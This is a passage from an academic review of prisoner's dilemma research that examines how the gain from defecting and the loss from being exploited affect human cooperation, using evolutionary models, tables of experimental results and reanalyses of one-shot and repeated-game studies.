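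Donation games cannot provide this test because they lie exactly on the boundary, and Clark and colleagues note that many earlier studies of cooperation through reputation considered only these games. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, ran an experiment with random matching. They found that information about partners' past play may not improve cooperation by itself, and estimated that some players followed Always Defect. This is a reason for caution about all of these models, which show what a community could sustain once everyone has learned the right strategy, but not whether people will learn it.

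### Populations that learn or evolve

In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common, either because people copy them or because the players who use them have more offspring, so players don't need to work out their best strategy. When players meet at random, reciprocators spread only if their initial share of the population is above the basin of Always Defect, as explained earlier. A few scattered reciprocators in an infinitely large population therefore die out.

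They do better in a cluster. Suppose newcomers who play tit for tat meet each other in a share r of their supergames and meet defectors in the rest. They average r/(1 − δ) − (1 − r)ℓ, while the defectors, who hardly ever meet a newcomer, earn about 0. The newcomers spread if

r/(1 − r) > (1 − δ)ℓ.

The biologist William Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod used payoffs with g at 1 and ℓ at 1/2 in their 1981 article on the evolution of cooperation. With those payoffs and a δ of 0.9, r needs to be only about 5 per cent. If ℓ were 8, r would have to be 44 per cent. In this model, the loss therefore determines how hard it is for cooperation to get started. The gain does not affect the required r, because at that stage there is almost nobody to exploit. Once nearly everyone plays tit for tat, a rare defector almost always meets a cooperator, so whether cooperation can survive depends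 on g and not on ℓ.

In a finite population even a single reciprocator may take over by luck. In 2004 Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg worked out when selection makes this more likely than it would be for a strategy that earned the same as everyone else's. If the population is fairly large and earnings have only a weak effect on which strategies spread, the basin of Always Defect has to be below one third. For Grim or tit for tat, this one-third rule amounts to

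δ/(1 − δ) > g + 2ℓ.

Risk dominance requires δ/(1 − δ) to be at least g + ℓ, whereas the one-third rule requires it to exceed g + 2ℓ. The loss counts twice as heavily under the one-third rule because a strategy that starts with one player is rare for a long time, and most of its partners defect during that time. The condition is stricter in very small populations. With δ at 0.9 and g equal to ℓ, both must be below 3 in a large population and below 2.3 in a population of ten. In a population of two, selection never favours the reciprocator, because its only partner is a defector.

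Where players meet only their neighbours, cooperators can protect one another without reciprocity. In the grid simulated by Kitts and colleagues, agents copy the most successful of their eight neighbours. When a square block of nine cooperators is surrounded by defectors, the cooperator at the centre earns 8, one in the middle of a side earns 5 − 3ℓ, and the best-placed defectors earn 3(1 + g). The outer cooperators all neighbour the central one, so they keep cooperating as long as 8 exceeds 3(1 + g), which means g < 5/3, whatever the loss. For the block to grow, a defector next to it must have a cooperating neighbour who earns more than the defectors do. This requires 5 − 3ℓ > 3(1 + g), or g + ℓ < 2/3, so growth depends on the loss as well as the gain.

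This helps to explain why temporary changes can have lasting effects. If the loss falls for a while, blocks of cooperators may grow, and they need not shrink when it rises again. Kitts and colleagues found that some reductions in the loss, and some increases in the gain, kept affecting cooperation even after being fully reversed. They got similar results on a network of 2,400 large American companies linked by shared directors. However, the agents in these simulations only copy successful behavior, while a company that can remember which partner cheated it could respond in other ways.

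All of these models take the payoffs as given. In a 2014 model, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. Players could offer partners larger benefits by bearing larger costs. Cooperation often collapsed even as the potential reward for mutual cooperation grew. The donation game shows how both can happen. If the cost of giving rises from 1 to 2 and the benefit from 3 to 5, two givers each earn 3 instead of 2, but g and ℓ both rise from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes mutual cooperation harder to sustain.

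## Evidence from single encounters

Theories of repeated play predict that payoffs have no effect on cooperation when two people meet only once. If strangers still cooperate less when the loss is larger, there must be another cause, such as concern for the partner or habits formed in repeated dealings. Single encounters therefore provide the cleanest measure of each payoff's direct effect, but Gächter and colleagues found only seven earlier experiments that varied payoffs in a controlled way.

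### Changing the gain and the loss separately

Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, had people play four games with the same R and P, combining a high or low T with a high or low S. Greed and fear both helped to predict who cooperated, but greed had the larger effect. This is evidence against weighting the two equally, as Rapoport's K-index does.

Subjects faced a new partner in each game but learned the result before the next one began. Someone whose partner had just defected may have been warier in the next game, whatever its payoffs. Earlier experience did affect cooperation. Subjects who had first played coordination games and reached the outcome that was best for both players cooperated more afterwards, especially if they had kept the same partner throughout those games.

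*Dilemma games* (Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment by the same team that kept T and S fixed and varied R and P across six games. Greed and fear had similar effects. K predicts this, because with T − S fixed, taking a dollar off R lowers K by as much as adding a dollar to P. But both changes also shrink the benefit of mutual cooperation, and people may have reacted only to that. *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2012) reports a third result, that fear reduced cooperation considerably more than greed did across three games.

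### Raising the reward for mutual cooperation

In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each made one choice in one game and then guessed what share of the others had cooperated. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1.

| R | g | ℓ | K | Cooperated | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.17 | 23% | 32% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 34% | 43% |
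| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 51% | 48% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 60% | 58% |

Payoffs clearly have a large effect on cooperation between people who will never meet again. But the design cannot show which payoff difference matters, because raising R from 3 to 6 both lowers the gain from 4 dollars to 1 and raises the benefit of mutual cooperation from 1 dollar to 4. The loss stays at 1 dollar throughout.

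The paper's title credits "social surplus", the players' total earnings, but cooperating does not always increase that total in these games. When R is 3, the game fails the condition 2R > T + S, so someone who cared only about the total would defect on a partner they expected to cooperate. When R is 5 or 6, the same person would always cooperate.

Players also expected more cooperation when R was higher. Of those who thought that fewer than 10 per cent of the others had cooperated, 4 per cent cooperated themselves, compared with all 12 of those who thought that at least 90 per cent had. People may have adjusted their guesses to justify what they had just done, so Charness and colleagues asked another 199 people, who did not play, to guess the same rates. Their average guesses also rose with R, from 46 to 63 per cent.

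An extra dollar of R raised the chance of cooperating by about 12 percentage points overall, but by only about 3 points among people who made the same guess about what their partner would do. This fits the models in which a change in payoffs works partly by changing what people expect of each other. Exactly how much of the effect comes through expectations is uncertain because people made their guesses after their choices.

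### Mengel's comparison of 96 studies

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) compares results from 96 studies that used many different payoffs and had more than 3,500 participants in total. It adds an index of efficiency, (R − P)/R, to those of risk, (P − S)/P, and temptation, (T − R)/T. If T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, risk is 0.5, temptation is 0.375 and efficiency is 0.6. Mengel found that risk best explains why cooperation varies across one-shot games, while temptation best explains why it varies across finitely repeated ones. Women cooperated more than men when risk was low and less when it was high, with no difference on average.

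In an article for LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that people usually fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, not because they are greedy. One example is the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk. In the terms used here, g is 1 and ℓ is 0. A team led by Martijn van Assem found "surprisingly high" cooperation on the show. Mengel advises policymakers to make cooperating less risky rather than make defecting less tempting.

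### The same data with only standard dilemmas

In *Golden Balls*, a player whose partner steals earns no more by stealing than by splitting, so the game is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. Some games in Mengel's data share this feature. Gächter and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 73 games that people played once or with changing partners, and then dropped the games that break the usual conditions. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the cooperation rate when that index rises by 1 and the other two stay the same, so −0.255 means a fall of 25.5 percentage points.

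| Games included | Number | Risk | Temptation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −0.255 | 0.003 | 0.291 |
| T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.142 | 0.050 | 0.360 |
| The same, and 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.045 | −0.492 | 0.301 |
| The same, but 2R ≤ T + S | 30 | −0.178 | −0.165 | 0.443 |

In seven of the games, a player facing a defector earns at least as much by cooperating as by defecting. Dropping these games cuts Mengel's coefficient on risk by more than two fifths. Part of Mengel's result therefore reflects whether players have anything to lose by cooperating, rather than how much they could lose.

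In the 36 standard dilemmas, the coefficient on risk is close to zero but very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.123, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, about −0.30 to 0.21, includes Mengel's original estimate of −0.255. The coefficient on temptation is large but just as uncertain. The re-analysis shows that Mengel's evidence about risk comes mostly from unusual games, but it can't rule out an effect of risk in ordinary ones.

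The studies also differed in their instructions and procedures, which may have affected cooperation as much as the payoffs did. Gächter and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments.

### Eight games and three samples

In the first experiment, 62 students at the University of Nottingham each played 15 standard dilemmas and learned no results until the end. Some of these games differed only in S. With T at 12 pounds, R at 10.80 and P at 4.80, cooperation was 65 per cent when S was 4.60, 68 per cent when it was 2.40 and 55 per cent when it was 0. With R at 8.40 instead, the corresponding rates were 53, 56 and 60 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant.

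The main experiments used eight games, all with R at 500 tokens. T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S was set to give a risk index of 0.55 or 0.90. In the first study, 162 Nottingham students and 160 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played all eight games without feedback. In the second, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played one game each.

| Game | T | P | S | g | ℓ | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
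|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 90 | 1 | 0.37 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 1 | 0.60 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 5 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 1 | 2.20 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 6 | 600 | 400 | 40 | 1 | 3.60 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 7 | 800 | 400 | 180 | 3 | 2.20 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
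| 8 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 3 | 3.60 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

For each index, four pairs of games differ only in that index. For example, games 1 and 2 differ only in S, and games 1 and 3 differ only in T. The next table shows the average change in cooperation across each index's four pairs, in percentage points.

| Change | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
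| S lowered (more risk) | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| T raised (more temptation) | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| P and S doubled (less efficiency) | −10 | −5 | −8 |

In Gächter and colleagues' regressions, risk has no significant effect in any sample. Temptation has a significant effect on people who saw all eight games but not on those who saw only one. Efficiency has a significant effect in all three samples, which the researchers call their most robust finding. They conclude that the best way to promote cooperation is to increase its shared benefit rather than reduce its risk.

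Gächter, Lee and colleagues changed their emphasis as they gathered more data. An early version of their work, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), found that temptation had the largest effect on cooperation and recommended reducing temptation. Their 2021 paper, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, still reported that temptation reduces cooperation. The later study, in which each person played one game, did not support this finding.

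Even the efficiency effect varied with T. Among the workers who played one game, doubling P and S lowered cooperation by 14 points in both pairs with the lower T, but by 3 points in one pair with the higher T and not at all in the other. The workers who played all eight games showed much the same pattern.

The labeling of the options in the one-game study also makes all its payoff effects look smaller. The two options were labeled only A and B, and a random draw decided which one meant cooperating. Cooperation was 31 points lower when B was the cooperative option, a far larger difference than any payoff produced. In the worked example that everyone read, A was the cooperative option. Some people may have carried this over to their own game instead of responding to its payoffs.

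The regressions are consistent with a modest effect of lowering S in these games, but not a large one. Among the students, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall in cooperation of about 8 points to a rise of 1. Among the workers who played one game, it runs from a fall of 5 to a rise of 4.

### Why the loss might not show up

Gächter and colleagues suggest that the loss matters only to people who expect the partner to defect, and that most of these people want to defect anyway. The beliefs Charness and colleagues collected make this less convincing. About half of those who expected 50 to 60 per cent of others to cooperate cooperated themselves. These people seem to have been close to undecided and saw a substantial chance of meeting a defector, so a larger loss should have swayed some of them.

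People may also respond in opposite directions. Wing Tung Au and colleagues measured how much of a gamble cooperation is by dividing R − S by the sum of R − S and T − P. Ng, Au and Lai (2024) call this index game riskiness in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas*. According to Gächter and colleagues, experiments in 2012 and 2016 found that risk-averse people cooperated more in less risky games, while risk-seeking people cooperated more in riskier ones. Lowering S raises the index, so it could make risk-averse people cooperate less and risk-seeking people cooperate more, leaving the average almost unchanged. But the index also rises when T falls or R rises, and the risk-seeking people may have been reacting to those changes instead.

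### How much of the dispute is about units

Mengel's indices sometimes rank games differently from g and ℓ, but the two sets of measures change together when only S or only T changes. Lowering S alone raises both risk and ℓ and leaves the other measures unchanged. Raising T alone does the same for temptation and g. The choice of index therefore does not explain the weak effect of S in the eight games.

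Efficiency is different because changing it also changes g and ℓ, which are measured in units of R − P. Between game 1 and game 5, Mengel's efficiency index falls from 0.60 to 0.20 while the risk and temptation indices stay the same, but g triples from 0.33 to 1 and ℓ rises sixfold, from 0.37 to 2.2. The finding that "only efficiency matters" is thus compatible with the view that g and ℓ both matter.

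Games 3 to 6 help separate the effects of g and ℓ, because g is 1 in all of them while ℓ rises almost tenfold. In these games, the students' cooperation rates were 36, 38, 38 and 33 per cent, and the rates for workers who played all eight games were 47, 40, 50 and 48 per cent. Neither series suggests much effect of ℓ. For workers who played one game, the rates were 59, 53, 47 and 50 per cent, so cooperation was about 7 points lower in the two games with the larger losses. With roughly 200 people per game, that difference is of borderline statistical significance.

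Gächter and colleagues also analysed their data with g and ℓ directly, separately for the four high-efficiency games and the four low-efficiency games. The table gives the estimated change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the loss or the gain rises by one unit. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Games | Sample | One more unit of loss | One more unit of gain |
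|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Students, eight games | −10.6 | −13.3* |
| 1 to 4 | Workers, eight games | −16.3 | −23.7* |
| 1 to 4 | Workers, one game | −1.0 | −8.3 |
| 5 to 8 | Students, eight games | −3.0 | −3.9* |
| 5 to 8 | Workers, eight games | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| 5 to 8 | Workers, one game | −0.4 | +2.1 |

The researchers read these results as confirming the earlier ones, since no estimate for the loss is significant. This was to be expected because R and P are the same within each group of four, so the new indices only rescale the comparisons they had already made.

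Among the students, a unit of loss reduced cooperation by an estimated four fifths or so as much as a unit of gain. The estimates for the loss are less certain, partly because the experiment changed the loss less. S fell by 70 or 140 tokens, while T rose by 200. The students' choices are therefore compatible with the loss having no effect, or an effect as large as that of the gain.

K, which gives gains and losses equal weight, fits these data well. Cooperation rises significantly with K in all three samples, by between 2 and 4 points for each 0.1. Gächter and colleagues treat this as support for efficiency, because both indices have R − P in the numerator. But K also falls whenever the loss grows. K also predicts that an extra unit of gain or loss should matter much less when both are already large, and the estimates for games 5 to 8 are much smaller than those for games 1 to 4.

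The design is limited because, when no payoff can be negative, large values of ℓ occur only where the benefit of mutual cooperation is small. If S cannot go below 0, ℓ cannot exceed P/(R − P), which is 2/3 when R is 500 and P is 200. Reaching game 5's ℓ of 2.2 with those values of R and P would have required an S of −460. Testing a large loss alongside a large benefit therefore requires games in which people can lose money.

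### Games with the same K

Gächter and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Moisan and colleagues, that found different cooperation rates in games with the same K. Their own first experiment contains examples too. Its 62 students played three of Brent Simpson's games, all with a K of 1/3, and other games, three of which have a K of about 1/2.

| T, R, P, S in pounds | g | ℓ | K | Cooperated |
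|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 56% |
| 8, 8, 6, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 8, 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 47% |
| 12, 8.40, 4.80, 4.60 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 53% |
| 12, 10.80, 4.80, 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 9.80, 5, 0.20, 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 76% |

In Simpson's games, cooperation was 16 percentage points higher when there was only a loss than when there was only a gain. Simpson's own subjects showed a similar difference, with cooperation at 59 per cent in the loss-only game and 44 per cent in the gain-only game. Neither game is a true prisoner's dilemma, however. In the loss-only game, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The difference therefore may not show that the gain deters cooperation more than the loss does.

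The fourth and fifth games are true dilemmas, and their results fit K well. The students cooperated about equally often in both, although one game has a large gain and almost no loss and the other has a small gain and a larger loss.

The last game is harder to explain, because its g and ℓ are almost the same as those of the fourth, yet cooperation was 23 points higher. Subtracting £4.60 from every payoff in the fourth game and then increasing each result by a third gives almost exactly the payoffs of the last one. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no sign that such rescaling matters in repeated games, but here it seems to. If both players defect, each gets £4.80 in the fourth game but only 20 pence in the last. Someone who values the first few pounds more than the next few has a stronger reason to cooperate when mutual defection leaves both players with almost nothing. Mengel's efficiency index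 also differs between the games, rising from 0.43 in the fourth to 0.96 in the last. This is a single pair of games with a small group of students, but it suggests that ratios of payoffs can reflect something relevant to cooperation that g and ℓ do not.

### The games people have seen before

People can also judge the same payoffs differently depending on the games they played earlier. In *Game Relativity*, Vlaev and Chater varied K across a series of dilemmas. Cooperation rose with K but also depended on the earlier games. People tended to repeat choices that had worked for them, and they judged each game by comparing its scope for cooperation with that of the games before it. In a later experiment, reported in *Context effects in games* (Vlaev and Chater, 2007), people played very cooperative and very uncooperative games against anonymous partners, and the order of the games changed how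 often they cooperated.

Gächter and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why temptation mattered only to people who played all eight games. Someone who has just seen a T of 600 notices when it becomes 800, while someone who sees only the 800 has nothing to compare it with and may pay more attention to the fact that both players do better by cooperating. If so, experiments with many games per person measure people's reaction to a change in the gain, which may be stronger than their reaction to its level. Ahn and colleagues' finding that greed outweighs fear comes from such an experiment. It may apply better to a shop owner who watches the profit from undercutting a rival grow than to one who has only known the larger profit.

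## Evidence from indefinitely and finitely repeated games

People cooperate less in repeated games when the loss is larger, and the effect does not fade as they gain practice. The standard theory of repeated games predicts that the size of the loss does not matter to people who expect to meet again, as long as g and δ stay the same. In Gächter and colleagues' one-shot games, by contrast, lowering S barely changed how often strangers cooperated.

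### The pooled data

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. The data cover 32 treatments, or combinations of g, ℓ and δ. In six of these, the players met only once. The loss ℓ ranged from 0.11 to 8. Every treatment lasted at least seven supergames, so Dal Bó and Fréchette could compare beginners with experienced players.

They estimated how the chance of cooperating in the first round depends on the gain, the loss and δ. The table gives the change in percentage points.

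| Change | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g rises by 1 | −8.0 | −12.2 | −15.6 |
| ℓ rises by 1 | −5.6 | −8.4 | −14.4 |
| δ rises by 0.1 | +1.7 | +4.8 | +8.7 |

If 40 per cent of players cooperate in the seventh supergame, for example, raising ℓ by 1 should reduce that to about 32 per cent. In the running example (T = 120, R = 75, P = 30, S = 15), raising ℓ by 1 means lowering S by 45 points, from 15 to −30. Lowering S to 0 adds only 1/3 to ℓ and should reduce cooperation by about 3 percentage points. These figures are slopes for an average game and become less accurate for large changes.

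The estimated effect of the loss grows from 5.6 points in the first supergame to 8.4 in the seventh. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the effect really grew, but there is no sign that it was disappearing. Defenders of the standard theory can argue that fear of being cheated is a mistake that experience corrects, but then the effect should shrink with practice.

The further rise to 14.4 points is harder to interpret because fewer than half the subjects played 15 supergames, and none of those who did faced a loss above 2. A slope fitted to losses of both 0.5 and 8 will probably be flatter than one fitted only to small losses. With fewer subjects, the last estimate is also significant only at the 10 per cent level.

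A unit of loss affected cooperation about 70 per cent as much as a unit of gain in the first and seventh supergames, and over 90 per cent as much in the fifteenth. The margins of error are wide enough that the two could have equal weight, as they do in Rapoport's K-index.

Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

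### How well the theories sort the games

The next table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round, grouped first by whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and then by whether it is risk dominant.

| Cooperation is | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| not risk dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
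| risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Subjects learned to defect in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, while about half cooperated at every stage in games where it could. Risk dominance, which takes the loss into account, separates the games somewhat better. In the fifteenth supergame, cooperation rates differed by 43 percentage points when games were divided by risk dominance, compared with 36 when they were divided by whether cooperation could be an equilibrium.

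In five treatments, cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. The average cooperation rate in these treatments was 17 per cent in the seventh supergame, slightly below the 20 per cent in the eight treatments where cooperation was not an equilibrium.

The basin of Always Defect, which measures how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperating, allows a finer comparison. The table sorts all 32 treatments by basin and gives the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame. The averages weight each treatment equally.

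| Basin | Treatments | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 6 | 59 | 87 | 73 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 7 | 30 | 68 | 46 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 6 | 30 | 57 | 45 |
| 0.50 to 0.85 | 5 | 0 | 32 | 17 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 42 | 20 |

Basin size distinguishes games that are very favourable to cooperation from those that are very unfavourable, but it is a poor guide to how much cooperation occurs in the games in between. Treatments with basins between 0.15 and 0.30 produced no more cooperation, on average, than those with basins between 0.30 and 0.50. High cooperation requires a very small basin, and risk dominance alone is not enough to produce it.

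The basin also cannot explain why cooperation differs between one-shot games, because it is 1 in all of them. The 42 per cent cooperation rate in the bottom row comes from the one-shot treatment with a gain of 0.33 and a loss of 0.11. In the other five one-shot treatments, the gain and loss were both larger, and between 5 and 27 per cent cooperated.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also ran a regression on 45,991 first-round choices that included the gain (g), the loss (ℓ), δ, both criteria and the basin. The gain no longer had a significant effect, but another unit of loss still lowered cooperation by about 4 points. The loss may deter people for reasons outside the theory. But the regression used the basin only where cooperation was risk dominant, so the estimated effect of the loss may instead reflect differences among the other games, which include the one with a loss of 8.

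In the same regression, subjects whose last partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of the next supergame, although they usually faced someone new. An unusually long supergame also raised the chance of cooperating in the next one, by about 6 percentage points if it lasted 15 rounds instead of 5.

### Changing only the loss

Spagnolo and colleagues tested their theory on 200 subjects in ten sessions, using payoffs for which its predictions differ from those of the standard theory. In the clearest comparison, g was 1 and δ was 0.75 in both games, while ℓ was 1 in one and 8 in the other. The standard threshold is the same in both games, but the larger loss raises the basin from 0.33 to 0.80.

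Other studies have also used g = 1 and δ = 0.75. The table shows cooperation in the first round of the seventh supergame for each study.

| Loss (ℓ) | Subjects | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 114 | 54% |
| 1 | 42 | 40% |
| 8 | 20 | 0% |

Cooperation falls from each row to the next, and nobody cooperated when the loss was 8. Of the 42 subjects with a loss of 1, 20 came from Spagnolo and colleagues' experiment and 22 from one that Anna Dreber and colleagues published in 2008. The first two rows come from two other teams, whose instructions and subjects may have differed.

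The difference between 40 per cent and zero would be very unlikely to arise by chance if every subject had decided independently. But all 20 subjects with a loss of 8 took part in one session, where they kept meeting members of the same group. If a few early defections discouraged the others from cooperating, the whole group could end up defecting. The session is therefore closer to a single observation than to 20.

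Two more of Spagnolo and colleagues' games support the same conclusion. The first had a gain of 0.75 and a loss of 1.25, while the second had a smaller gain of 0.5 but a larger loss of 3.5. Under the standard theory, cooperation should be easier to sustain in the second game, because its threshold is 0.33 rather than 0.43. With δ at 0.75, however, 10 of 20 subjects cooperated in the first game and 1 of 20 in the second. When another 20 people played the second game with δ at 0.875, 6 cooperated. The longer expected game thus offset part of the larger loss's effect, as the theory of strategic uncertainty predicts.

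These results are strong evidence that a very large loss can stop people from cooperating, even when they could sustain cooperation according to the standard theory. They show less about ordinary losses, and the evidence on raising ℓ from, say, 0.5 to 1 comes mainly from comparing results across laboratories.

### Experiments that move the gain and the loss together

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, the best-known on experienced players, cannot isolate the effect of the loss because only R and δ varied between treatments. In it, 266 New York University students each played between 23 and 77 supergames. The last two columns give first-round cooperation, averaged over all supergames.

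| R | g | ℓ | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 39% | 85% |

Raising R from 32 to 48 almost eliminated the gain and also cut ℓ by more than two thirds, although P and S stayed the same. Either change, or both, could have caused the rise in cooperation.

Dal Bó and Fréchette reused the payoffs with R at 32 and 48 in a later experiment with 672 people. That experiment and the original supplied almost two fifths of the subjects in the pooled data, and g and ℓ rise and fall together in both. The estimate of ℓ's separate effect therefore depends heavily on differences between laboratories and on Spagnolo and colleagues' small sessions.

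One comparison within the 2011 experiment does favour the basin, a measure that includes the loss, over the margin by which δ exceeds the standard threshold. That margin is 0.42 with R at 48 and δ at 0.5, but 0.35 with R at 40 and δ at 0.75, so it predicts more cooperation in the first case. The basin is smaller in the second case, at 0.27 rather than 0.38, which predicts more cooperation there. Cooperation was indeed higher in the second case, at 61 per cent rather than 39, but this could also be because people simply cooperate more in longer games.

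Experience also made the payoffs matter more. In the first supergame, cooperation at a δ of 0.75 was 34 per cent with R at 32 and 37 per cent with R at 40. In supergames that began after more than 110 rounds of play, cooperation was 71 per cent in the three treatments where it was risk dominant, 22 per cent in the two where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and between 5 and 6 per cent where it was neither an equilibrium nor risk dominant.

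A 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó better tests whether the gain and the loss count equally, because its two payoff tables swap their values. The first table has a gain of 1.17 and a loss of 0.83, and the second has a gain of 0.83 and a loss of 1.17, so both have a K of 1/3. The rates below cover all rounds and come from *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016).

| Length of game | g = 1.17, ℓ = 0.83 | g = 0.83, ℓ = 1.17 |
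|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 rounds | 12% | 13% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 24% | 25% |
| Random, δ = 0.5 | 23% | 31% |
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 35% | 36% |

In three of the four rows, the swap made almost no difference, as K predicts. The exception is the game with a δ of 0.5, where the larger gain raises the standard threshold to 0.54, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with the smaller gain. The gain thus seems to have an extra effect when it determines whether mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. However, the swap moved only a third of a unit between the gain and the loss, so this comparison could have missed a moderate difference in their weights.

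### A model of 168,386 decisions

Nay and Vorobeychik assembled these rates while building a model to predict cooperation in new games. They collected 168,386 decisions from eight experiments with 30 sets of payoffs and rules. One equation predicts a player's first move from the features of the game. Another predicts later moves from the same features, the round number and what both players did in the previous round.

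The model was tested by leaving out one game at a time, fitting the equations to the other 29 and predicting the decisions in the omitted game. It correctly predicted 68 per cent of first moves and 86 per cent of later ones. Predictions based only on the average level of cooperation were correct 48 and 62 per cent of the time. Much of the model's success in later rounds comes from people tending to repeat their own last move.

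Because of this habit, first-round choices affect later cooperation. In simulations of a game with average features, players cooperated in 68 per cent of later rounds if everyone cooperated in the first round, and in 18 per cent if everyone defected. A change in payoffs can therefore affect the whole supergame even if it directly changes only the first move.

The model includes payoffs in two forms, as K and as (R − S)/(T − S). Cooperation rises with both, but much more strongly with the second. Nay and Vorobeychik conclude that widening the gap between R and S matters more than widening the gap between R and P. This is odd advice if taken literally, because lowering S also widens the gap between R and S.

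The greed and fear indices help explain the result. The second measure equals 1 minus the greed index, so if K stays the same, it can rise only if greed falls and fear rises by the same amount. The model therefore implies that greed discourages cooperation more than fear does, as Ahn and colleagues found in single encounters. Fear can still discourage cooperation, because a higher fear index lowers K if greed is unchanged.

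In the model, the net effect of S on cooperation depends on the weights and on δ. In the running example, lowering S from 15 to 0 reduces K from 0.43 to 0.38, which should discourage cooperation, but raises the other measure from 0.57 to 0.63, which should encourage it. A model that predicts behaviour well across many games can still predict the effect of changing one payoff poorly, especially if few of those games differ only in that payoff.

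### Games of known length

When players know which round is the last, backward induction predicts defection from the start, whatever the payoffs. Mengel's comparison of earlier studies found that cooperation in such games is best explained by temptation, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Embrey and colleagues asked whether the loss from cooperating with a defector affects cooperation by changing the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, as it does in games with random endings.

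Adapting the basin is easy. A random ending gives an average of δ/(1 − δ) further rounds after the first, while a game of H rounds gives exactly H − 1. The basin is therefore

ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g).

Two players who cooperate throughout earn H each, and H rises with the length of the game. But a Grim player who meets a defector loses ℓ only once, however long the game is. A longer game therefore makes cooperation more valuable without making it riskier. The formula is only a rough guide to opening moves, because even a cooperative player does better to defect in the last round.

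Embrey and colleagues first reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects. First-round cooperation fell as g rose and increased with the number of rounds. When they added basin size to the analysis, it had a significant effect of its own, and the estimates for g and ℓ became smaller. But payoffs were similar across these experiments, so games with a small basin were nearly always long.

They therefore ran a new experiment with two payoff tables and two game lengths. R and P were the same in both tables, but the harder table had a higher T and a lower S.

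| g and ℓ | Rounds | Basin | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.83 | 4 | 0.85 | Fell to about 20% |
| 2.5 and 2.83 | 8 | 0.39 | Mostly 40–60% |
| 1 and 1.42 | 4 | 0.41 | Mostly 40–60% |
| 1 and 1.42 | 8 | 0.19 | Rose to nearly 90% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the two middle games to have matching basins. One had eight rounds and the other four, but opening cooperation did not differ significantly. Harsher payoffs in the eight-round game cancelled out the effect of the extra rounds. If people cooperated more in long games mainly because it is hard to reason back through so many rounds, as many researchers had assumed, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation. Because the harsher payoffs combined a larger gain with a larger loss, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

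Payoffs also affect how cooperation later breaks down. With practice, most subjects learned to cooperate until a planned round, as long as their partner did too, and then defect for the rest of the game. In the eight-round game with payoffs more favorable to cooperation, more subjects cooperated in the first round over time, but those who cooperated beyond it stopped sooner. The most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier every ten supergames.

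Consider a player who plans to start defecting in round 7 and wonders whether to start in round 6 instead. The answer depends on when the partner plans to start:

- If the partner plans to start in round 6, switching saves the player ℓ.
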